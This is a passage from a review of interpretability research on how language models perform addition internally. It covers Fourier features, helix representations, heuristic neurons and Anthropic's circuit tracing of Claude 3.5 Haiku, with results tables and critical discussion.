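| Period 10 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.12 | 3 |

The short waves easily rule out 107 and 109, but they give every number ending in 8 the same score as 108. Long waves break the tie. A wave with a period of 520 is almost flat between 107 and 108, so it barely separates them, but it only needs to separate 108 from 98, which it does about a hundred times better. In GPT-2-XL the waves had different heights, but the five largest together were enough to pick out 108.

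The researchers also tested each wave alone. With only the period-2 wave left, 99.59 percent of the model's answers were correctly odd or even. With only the period-520 wave left, more than 96 percent were wrong, but they clustered around the right answers.

In the main ablation, the researchers filtered out either the long waves or the short ones (those with periods up to about 10) from the outputs of different layers. These are the percentages of correct answers, compared with 99.74 for the intact model:

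| Layers filtered | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12 | 78.36 |
| MLP | 35.89 | 98.10 |
| Both | 5.94 | 27.08 |

The mistakes changed as expected. Without the long waves from the MLP layers, the model still got the units digit right, but its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from attention instead caused errors of less than 6.

Tianyi Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly determine its units digit. The evidence for the MLP layers' role is stronger. Removing the short waves from the MLP layers alone did little harm, but removing them after attention had lost its own lowered accuracy by another 51 points. The MLP layers therefore seem to supply enough of the same information to make up for much of the loss when only attention loses its short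 waves.

### The periods are already in the number vectors

The token vectors for numbers in GPT-2-XL and other pretrained models contain the same periods before any layer has processed them. A copy of GPT-2-XL that started from random weights and was trained on the sums had no waves with short periods and reached only 94.44 percent accuracy. All its answers were within 2 of the right one, as one would expect from a model that estimates size well but has no way to determine the last digit.

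The researchers then tested whether pretrained token vectors would help GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, learn addition. Trained from random weights, the model got 53.95 percent of new sums right. When they gave it the pretrained vectors, kept those fixed and trained everything else from random weights, it reached 100 percent in all five runs and learned much faster. The pretrained vectors helped a great deal, but the experiment can't show how much of the help came from their periodic part, because they also contained everything else learned in pretraining, including information about size.

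Models without the extra training showed similar signs. When GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models, had four solved examples in the prompt, their layers produced waves with the same periods. Of the wrong answers, 93 percent of GPT-J's, 73 percent of Phi-2's, and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's were off by a multiple of 10. But the researchers couldn't examine the internals of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and a model that handled each digit separately would make the same kind of mistake.

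In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) argued that models represent digits separately. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When it had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit, it was wrong 8 percent of the time if they differed in the hundreds, 3 percent for the tens and 6 percent for the units. If it had compared the numbers by their positions on a line, it should have made by far the fewest errors on the hundreds.

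They then trained circular probes, which map an activation to a point on a circle. Each digit of a number has its own probe, and in base 10 digit t belongs at 36t degrees. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right. The base 10 probes recovered 91 percent of the numbers from Llama 3 8B and 92 percent from Mistral 7B. Probes for bases 9 and 11, which need just as many digits, recovered only 7 to 12 percent. A single probe with 2,000 positions on its circle failed almost completely.

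The Llama result is more surprising because Llama has a single token for 375, so it must have learned that token's digits from text. Mistral uses a separate token for each digit.

To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and changed the activation at the number in layer 3. Moving the activation to the opposite side of the tens circle turns the 7 into a 2, so the model should answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 percent of cases for the tens digit and 15 percent each for the units and hundreds digits. About half of the answers were at least close. A similar intervention on a straight line representing number size worked less than 1 percent of the time.

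The circles clearly influence the answer, but the intervention failed too often for the model to rely on them alone. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may keep other representations of the number, or may already have copied some information elsewhere before layer 3. Adding 0 requires only copying the number, so the experiment is weak evidence about addition itself.

### One line and four circles

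Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined size and periods in a single formula. They approximated the activation h at the token for a number a as

h(a) = C · B(a), where

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

B(a) is a list of nine numbers. C is a matrix, fitted to the model's activations, that turns the list into a vector of the same length as those activations. The first number in the list increases linearly with a, and each pair after it gives a point on a circle. A line and one circle together trace out a helix, like a coiled spring. The researchers call their combination of one line and four circles a generalized helix. For a = 37, the positions on the four circles correspond to remainders of 1 modulo 2, 2 modulo 5, 7 modulo 10 and 37 modulo 100.

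The researchers applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 359 and found that periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They also included period 100, partly because people count in base 10. Choosing the periods involved some judgement, and the period-2 peak disappeared when they added the number 360 to the analysis. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) warns more generally that periodic peaks don't guarantee that the model's activations cleanly separate numbers with different remainders. A causal test was therefore essential.

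The researchers tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent. None had extra training on sums.

The causal test was a form of activation patching. If the source is 26 + 31 = 57 and the prompt to be changed is 58 + 31, ordinary patching copies the saved activation at 26 over the one at 58. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead inserted the point that their formula gives for 26. If the formula captures what the model uses, the score for 57 should rise nearly as much as it does with the saved activation.

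They compared the helix with three alternatives. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and they kept nine of these to match the nine terms in the formula. The other two were the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the largest rise in the right answer's score at any layer of GPT-J, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts:

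| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

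For addition, the helix produced 86 percent of the full effect with nine numbers in place of 4,096. It also beat PCA, even though PCA can use the directions in which the activations vary most and doesn't have to fit a formula. Most of the helix's effect came from its circles. The polynomial, which can represent a number's size but not a repeating pattern, did badly.

Three further tests supported the result. A helix fitted to 80 percent of the numbers also worked on the other 20 percent, so the result was not just overfitting. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect. Removing the helix directions from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

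The helix did worse than PCA on division by 5, on multiplication by 1.5 and on the equation. The equation's answer is a itself, so the model apparently uses information that the helix leaves out even when it only has to reproduce a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number representations may contain further structure, and limit their stronger claim to addition.

### Four steps through GPT-J

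Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how the helices move through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, and a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

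Few components matter much. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads gave 84 percent of the effect of patching them all, and 11 of the 28 MLPs gave 95 percent. At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b matched the activation at the last token better than 27 principal components did. About 1 percent of the neurons were enough to solve 80 percent of the prompts. The inputs to these neurons rose and fell with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and replacing the inputs with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of the performance.

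In this account, the MLPs do the adding and the late attention heads pass on the sum. That differs from GPT-2-XL, where attention appeared to work out the units digit. The models may work differently, or GPT-2-XL's attention layers may also have been passing on the results of earlier MLPs, since a layer can promote the right digit without having calculated it.

The helix may also explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 45.7 percent of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last step, where the final scores peak at every tenth number, so the strongest alternatives to the right answer are the numbers 10 above and below it. Missed carries don't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, since these were not significantly more common in sums where the units produced a carry.

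### Does a helix mean that the model rotates it?

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock algorithm. They regard the helix for a + b as "compelling evidence" that all three models use the algorithm, but that conclusion doesn't follow. If a model represents every number as a helix, its answer will lie on a helix however the model found it. For example, a table of memorized sums that returned the vector for 57 would pass the same test.

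The Clock differs from other methods in step 3, where it combines the two numbers by multiplying their sines and cosines. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J does this but say that they couldn't isolate the calculation. They also acknowledge that the Pizza algorithm uses circles differently, and that the Clock may be only one of several methods in a model. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for a + b had less effect than in the other two models.

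Helices also occur outside addition. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that a helix accounts for 69 percent of the variation in how Llama-3.1-8B represents the number of characters in a line of text. This suggests that a helix may be a general way to store a quantity.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a case in which inferring a model's algorithm from the shape of its representations gives the wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months of the year in a circle, but to find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than going halfway round the circle.

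The researchers established this by patching. They found a small set of directions at the last token that held the result, and copied that part of the activation from a question about months into an ordinary sum. In more than 60 percent of cases the model then answered with the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100. It never answered with a month. Copying the same part from 6 + 8 into a question about months made it answer February. The sum appears after the MLP in layer 18, but the researchers couldn't reliably detect the circle for the answer month at the last token until layers 22 to 25, too late for it to have produced the sum.

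Llama has a circle of months that is easy to find, but it uses other circles for this calculation instead. Researchers trained probes on ordinary sums and found features with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Changing these features also changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. The researchers had to make the features ten times their normal size to get a clear effect, which suggests that other parts of the activation also influence the answer.

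They traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP. Ablating these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while ablating all the others in the same MLP cut it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each period. Each neuron pushes the result in one direction on its group's circle, and the pushes add up to the correct angle. For 18 + 4 = 22, the period-5 group points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

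This fills in much of what was missing from step 3, though for a different model, by identifying the neurons that turn two numbers into the angle of their sum, one period at a time. But it doesn't show that these neurons use the Clock's multiplication. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two signals, which would suit the Clock well. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, each signal depended on a different number when the questions were about months, weekdays and hours, but in ordinary addition, both signals in every neuron depended on both numbers. Neurons that each respond to a simple repeating pattern also fit the rival account, in which models add with a collection of heuristics.

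### Testing the shape and its use separately

In November 2026, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, returned to the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. They examined activations at the equals sign for two-digit addition and multiplication, and asked four questions about quantities such as the sum, its units digit and the carry:

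1. Can the quantity be decoded from the activations?
2. What shape do its values form?
3. Does the shape belong to this quantity, or does it come from related ones?
4. Does the answer depend on the shape?

The answer to the first question was yes in 89 percent of cases, where a case is one quantity at one layer of one model on one task. All 338 clear results on the second question favoured either a torus (a surface formed from two circles) or a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number). This refines the helix account without refuting it, because the plain helix in the comparison had only one period, whereas the one Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted had four.

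For the third question, the researchers removed the directions associated with related quantities and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as a quantity's own only if the evidence for it became stronger, which happened in 19 percent of 1,330 cases. This standard is demanding because the units digit of a sum, for example, depends entirely on the two numbers being added, so its shape will nearly always come from them. Shapes that failed the test affected the answer about as often as those that passed (42 against 41 percent), so the test does little to identify which shapes the model uses.

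The fourth is more informative. The researchers ablated either every direction that the probe had found or only the directions that the shape occupied, of which there were at most five. These are the average losses of accuracy on addition, in percentage points:

| Model | All probe directions | Shape only | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 21.5 | 15.0 | 70% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 15.5 | 6.7 | 43% |
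| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 | 2.0 | 32% |

The shapes matter in all three models, but least in Llama, which is by far the best of the three at addition. That fits the weaker helix result that Kantamneni and Tegmark reported for Llama. Llama may rely on something else, or it may keep enough copies of the information to work without one of them. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases met the thresholds on all four questions, though most of the failures were on the third.

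### Sums with more than one token

All these studies of addition used answers that fit into a single token. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied longer sums in Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes one digit per token. The model added three ten-digit numbers, so the carry into a column could be as high as 2.

In the last layer, just before the model wrote the fifth digit of the answer, the activations formed ten clusters, one for each digit. Each cluster was subdivided by the incoming carry. Columns with the same sum before carrying lay along a path from one digit to the next. If a column's digits add to 1, for example, the path runs from 1 through 2 to 3 as the carry rises from 0 to 2.

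Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. In hundreds, these are 1.4 and 0.11, which add up to 1.51, and the whole-number part, 1, is the carry. If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, it should make most of its mistakes when the true value is close to a whole number, and it did. A curve based on this idea explained 80 percent of the variation in error rates, with a typical noise of 0.05. The noise rose to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five.

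This would also explain why models seem to use only the next column or so to predict a carry, as Baeumel and colleagues had proposed. Each unit in the next column is worth a tenth of a carry, but a unit three columns away is worth only a thousandth, far less than the noise.

An intervention supports the idea. Pushing an activation along one of the paths changed the digit the model wrote, and the two borderline errors the researchers tested needed smaller pushes than the two secure answers.

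The researchers also tried to correct errors by using one probe to read the column's own sum and another to estimate the carry, then changing the model's digit if it didn't match these readings. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26 to 89.56 percent. A probe trained only to predict the right digit reached 89.13 percent, so understanding the geometry did little to improve the correction. In a separate test, replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised accuracy to 96.0 percent, which confirms that carries are the main weak point.

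In these activations, 0 and 9 lie far apart, whereas on a circle of the ten digits they would be neighbours. This needn't contradict the helix studies, which found their circles mostly in the number tokens and the middle layers. The last layer prepares the output, so it makes sense that its activations cluster around the digits the model can write. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed similar patterns of paths and errors.

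A model can represent numbers well internally and still fail to add longer ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes training that improved models' internal representations of numbers, but the models' accuracy collapsed when the numbers had more digits.

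## Do pretrained models add with a bag of heuristics?

Researchers developed the helix account by studying how models represent numbers and then looking for the calculation. Others began with the components that calculate, and concluded that language models have no general procedure for addition. They argue that a model combines many simple rules, none of which determines the answer alone. Both accounts are supported by causal evidence, some of it from the same models, and they are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

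### Which parts of the network calculate?

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) made one of the first attempts to find where pretrained language models do arithmetic. They asked GPT-J questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", covering the four basic operations on whole numbers up to 300. Using pairs of questions with different numbers, they applied activation patching to one attention or MLP layer at a time.

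The components with large effects were the first MLP layer at the two numbers and, at the last token, attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. This suggests that attention collects the numbers and the late MLPs calculate the answer. But questions with different numbers usually have different answers, so the test can't distinguish a component that carries the numbers from one that carries the answer.

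Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The late MLPs now had far less effect, as expected if they mainly supply the answer. The effect of attention hardly changed, so attention mainly carries the numbers in the question. They found the same pattern in Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-7B and Goat, the version of LLaMA that Liu and Low had trained on arithmetic.

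In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found a similar division of labor in GPT-NeoX-20B, but not in GPT-2 XL, which is bad at arithmetic. They applied the logit lens after every attention and MLP layer. The first number was the top token after some attention layer in 49 percent of sums and the second in 45 percent, but usually not both in the same sum. They suggest that the model uses one number as the input to a function and gradually transforms the other into the answer. This is a lot to conclude from the logit lens, and they accept that the missing number must be present in a less visible form.

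### Neurons that follow simple rules

Neither study explains how the MLPs turn two numbers into an answer. Nikankin and colleagues tried to explain this in October 2024, using Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their circuit for Llama3-8B preserved 96 percent of the model's performance but still contained whole MLP layers with thousands of neurons each. The researchers patched these neurons one at a time and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to calculate the answers. For each of the four operations, roughly 45 percent of the important neurons were unique to that operation, so they analyzed the operations separately.

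To understand a neuron, the researchers plotted how strongly it fired for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300, and used the logit lens to see which answers it promoted. These are some of the neurons they found in Llama3-8B:

| Layer | Operation | When the neuron fires | Tokens it promotes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Addition | The answer is in or near the 250s | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| 29 | Subtraction | The answer is a multiple of 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
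| 30 | Subtraction | The two numbers are equal | 0, 000, 006, 002 |
| 17 | Addition | One of the numbers leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 | 2, 542, 792, 979 |

The neurons in layers 29 to 31 promote answers that fit their rules. The layer 17 neuron responds to a property of a single number, which isn't enough to favour any answer. Nine of the ten tokens it promotes most strongly end in 2, as do half of the numbers that fit its rule, so it seems to represent the number in the question, not the answer. Neurons like this probably pass information to later layers.

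Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics, and their example of how the rules combine is 226 − 68 = 158. A neuron in layer 24 fires when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and promotes the numbers in that range. Other types of neuron respond to whether a number is even, or to particular digits. In a simplified version with four rules, each adds one point to every answer that fits:

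| Possible answer | 148 | 156 | 157 | 158 | 168 | 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last digit is 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

158 is the only answer that fits all of the rules, though no single rule is enough to identify it. The real model has many more neurons, which contribute by different amounts.

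To find out how common such neurons are, the researchers listed possible rules: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal numbers and, for division, small sets of answers. They counted a neuron as following a rule if at least 60 percent of the problems on which it was most active fitted that rule. By this standard, 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

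That percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds because the list was long, the researchers wrote it after looking at the neurons, and a neuron could miss 40 percent of the problems and still pass. The researchers acknowledge that they imposed human categories on the network.

### What happens when the rules are removed?

Nikankin and colleagues tested the causal role of the rules in two ablation experiments. In one, they set to zero every neuron that implemented a single rule, such as "the first number is even". Accuracy fell more on problems that fitted the rule than on problems that didn't. The average fall was 29 points from 95 percent, so the model could often answer correctly without any one rule.

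In the other experiment, they ablated the neurons whose rules applied to a given problem. Accuracy dropped much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply, so the labels predict which neurons matter for a given problem. But neurons are usually active when their rule applies and inactive otherwise, and removing active neurons should do more harm under almost any theory of how the model adds. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the labels than for the claim that there is no underlying algorithm.

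The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the failures had more matching neurons, whereas a lack of suitable rules would have meant fewer. But the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly lower in the failures. The researchers concluded that the model has the rules it needs but sometimes applies them too weakly. The difference was small and the comparison covered only 100 problems, so this is only a plausible lead.

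The four models differed greatly in accuracy on problems with numbers up to 300. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

(The smaller models' scores on division are misleading, because half of those problems have an answer that rounds down to 0.) GPT-J did far better for Kantamneni and Tegmark, who used numbers below 100 and added instructions to the prompt. Nikankin and colleagues searched for circuits using only problems the model answered correctly, so their account of subtraction in Pythia covers 4 percent of the problems. The evidence from the two Llama models is much more representative.

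Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in training, so Nikankin and colleagues could examine it from step 23,000, the earliest copy they tested that did arithmetic well, to the end at step 143,000. The neurons gradually took on their final roles. At each point, the neurons that would keep their roles to the end of training accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Ablating just 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every point.

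This suggests that heuristics were the main method throughout that period and didn't replace an earlier one. The small networks that learned modular addition changed more, switching from memorized answers to the Clock. Pythia could have made a similar switch before step 23,000, though.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar mixture of rules in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Individual neurons often do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLP layers with 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. They traced how the features influenced one another on a particular prompt, then checked the result by changing activations in Claude itself.

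On 36 + 59, they found two main paths:

- **The approximate path** combines "about 36" with "about 60" and produces "the sum is about 92".
- **The last-digit path** combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and produces "the sum ends in 5".

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so Claude can get the right answer without a separate step for carrying. The rough total already includes the ten that a person would carry, and it only has to be within 5 of the right answer.

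Interventions supported the idea that different paths supply the tens digit and the last digit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, and only the last digit changed.

The features that combine a final 6 with a final 9 work like an entry in a table of one-digit sums. A network needs this intermediate step because a single unit can't recognize "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Suppose a unit adds one signal from each number and fires if the total is positive. Together, the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 contain the same four signals as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the unit fires for both sums that equal 5, at least one of the other two totals must also be positive, so the unit also fires for a sum of 4 or 6. The network can instead have one unit for each combination of digits and let several of them activate a later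 unit for the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the table entry for 6 and 9 is also active outside written sums. One example is astronomical tables, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the component is reusable, and it counts against Claude having memorized each kind of text separately.

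The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Yet when they traced that conversation, they found the same features active as in the bare sum. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, and learned to add through a separate effect of training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes Claude as apparently unaware of its own strategies. Even this one example shows that a model's description of its arithmetic is poor evidence of how it calculates.

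Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successes. The substitute units also don't reproduce Claude exactly, so some of the structure may come from the method.

### Can the same neuron be a heuristic and part of a Clock?

Nikankin and colleagues wrote before the helix paper appeared, but they responded to Tianyi Zhou and colleagues' work on Fourier features. They considered it significant but thought it described only part of a more complex mechanism, and noted that it mainly concerned a model with extra training on sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark cited the heuristics paper as claiming that models add without a definite algorithm, but argued that three models use the Clock. They didn't try to refute the evidence for heuristics, and they allowed that the Clock might be one method among several.

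Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each important neuron in GPT-J with a formula of this form:

N(a, b) = the sum, over t = a, b and a + b, of c·t + Σ k·cos(2π(t − d)/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The fitted numbers c, k and d set the slope, height and starting point of each component. Suppose a neuron's input is just one of these waves, with t = a + b, T = 10 and d = 8, and the neuron fires only when the wave is above 0.9. The wave reaches 1 when the sum ends in 8 but only 0.81 when it ends in 7 or 9, so the neuron fires only for sums ending in 8. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit-pattern heuristic, Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads the circle with period 10, and both descriptions would be right.

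Neurons of this periodic kind seem to be in the majority. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the same classification to important addition neurons in Llama-3-8B. About 72 percent of the labels they assigned for ordinary sums were remainders or digit patterns, which mostly repeat at regular intervals, and about 27 percent were ranges. (The first figure is a little too high for this purpose, because a rule about the hundreds digit is really a range.)

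The helix explains range neurons less easily. The longest wave in its formula repeats every 100, and raising one of the numbers by 100 returns every wave to the same height, changing only the straight-line part. A simple neuron that follows the formula and fires when the answer is 165 must therefore fire at least as strongly at either 65 or 265. This limit hardly matters for sums of two-digit numbers, which never exceed 198, but the range neurons in Llama3-8B were found in tests with numbers up to 300. Those neurons would need longer waves like those in GPT-2-XL, or the extra flexibility of Llama's neurons, which multiply two signals. Anthropic's researchers also found features for answers beginning with particular digits that didn't fit a description in waves.

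The two accounts differ mainly in how the neurons work together. In the Clock, each neuron helps to carry out one formula that covers every pair of numbers, whereas in a bag of heuristics each neuron covers its own set of problems, and nothing guarantees that the sets fit together. McCracken and colleagues' account of small networks, with its overlapping groups of answers, lies between the two.

The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues isolated in Llama-3.1-8B look like another intermediate case. Each responds to a simple pattern, but together they produce the correct angle for the sum on several circles. This count is compatible with the 3,200 neurons in the heuristics study because the two numbers come from different tests. Removing the 28 does great damage, so the model depends heavily on them, while the 3,200 are enough to calculate the answer when researchers neutralize the other neurons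 in the same layers. Feucht and colleagues warn that their mechanism may not extend to other models.

A sharper experiment would turn one number on the ten-step circle by a fraction of a step. In 23 + 45, turning the 3 by 18 degrees puts it halfway to 4. If the model adds angles, the sum should also turn by 18 degrees, and 68 and 69 should get about the same score from that circle. The sum should turn by the same amount whatever the second number is. If the model has separate neurons for particular pairs of digits, the answer should stay at 68 until the turn is large enough to switch off one neuron and switch on another, and the size of that turn should vary from pair to pair. Levy and Geva did a fairly similar experiment in which they turned a digit halfway round its circle, but they used sums that added 0, which a model can answer by copying.

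The result might still be unclear, because many neurons with overlapping rules could produce a nearly smooth rotation. Then "heuristics" and "Clock" would describe the same mechanism at different scales. Current evidence suggests something like this for the last digit, and less exact rules for the size of the answer.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If the heuristic neurons do the calculating, they should be active however someone writes the problem. Naganna and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with ordinary symbols, Python code and short word problems. The format made a large difference to accuracy. These are the percentages of multiplications that each model answered correctly:

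| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each format. The lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, which suggests that the formats share a small set of important neurons. In Llama-3-8B, keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them reduced performance far more than removing the same number of random neurons. The researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact, so these neurons are sufficient only for the last part of the calculation.

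The researchers then looked at problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying activations from code or word problems into ordinary arithmetic problems corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

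Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit in different states. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the high recovery rate is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because many of these neurons directly promote the answer. Copying them from a successful run therefore largely copies the answer. The experiment shows that the failed run can use this information, but doesn't explain why the neurons didn't supply it.

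The neurons' rules also varied more across formats than their importance did. On average, only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons (53.9 percent for addition) had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, although partial agreement was well above chance. A neuron may function slightly differently in each format, or the classification may be too rough to identify its function reliably.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared whole circuits in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a mostly different one to spell out the expression in words without calculating it. The circuits therefore seem to depend more on the task than on whether the prompt contains digits. The arithmetic circuits also had little in common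 with those for grammatical tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

Kisako and colleagues' test of the order of operations is more relevant to heuristics. They asked models which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5 comes first, and extracted the circuit for that task. A step-by-step method would have to work out the order before calculating, but neither this circuit nor the arithmetic circuit could fully do the other's task. They suggest that models may handle several terms at once, through memorization or a bag of heuristics. They present this as a hypothesis, and a model could instead work out the order differently when it calculates than when it names the first step. Their circuits map connections between components, so they can't show whether a component uses heuristics or a Clock.

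### What the evidence leaves out

Almost all this work concerns numbers that fit into one token. Llama 3 groups digits in threes, so its circuit for 226 + 68 covers roughly what the model needs for one column of a longer sum, but not lining up the columns or passing a carry through several of them. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the methods people use depend on separating a number into digits, so a model with single-digit tokens might work differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly note that Gemma-2-9B reads one digit at a time and needs some further procedure to combine the digits.

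Nikankin and colleagues suggested that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, and that activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs, may not be enough. This fits their account, because if hundreds of neurons each contribute a little, and the weak ones differ from problem to problem, a single vector is unlikely to correct them all. But they didn't test steering, a new architecture or a new training method, so their advice is an inference from the mechanism. The transfer experiment by Naganna and colleagues did correct nearly all the addition failures by changing activations, but only by using a run in which the model had already found the answer.

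## Why do models learn periodic representations of numbers?

The helix account and many of the heuristic neurons depend on patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Nobody programs these patterns into language models, yet very different models learn the same ones. In April 2026, Deqing Fu, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues tried to explain why in *Convergent Evolution*. The group includes all four researchers who first reported Fourier features in pretrained models. They concluded that people, themselves included, had read too much into such findings.

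### Peaks without a model

To look for periodic patterns, the researchers took a model's input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 in order, applied a Fourier transform to each coordinate, and added up each wave's strength across the coordinates. A peak at period 10 means waves of that length are much stronger than waves of slightly different lengths.

Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in everything the researchers examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, other architectures such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. They found the same peaks even without a model, when they counted how often each number token occurs in a large sample of text and took a Fourier transform of the counts.

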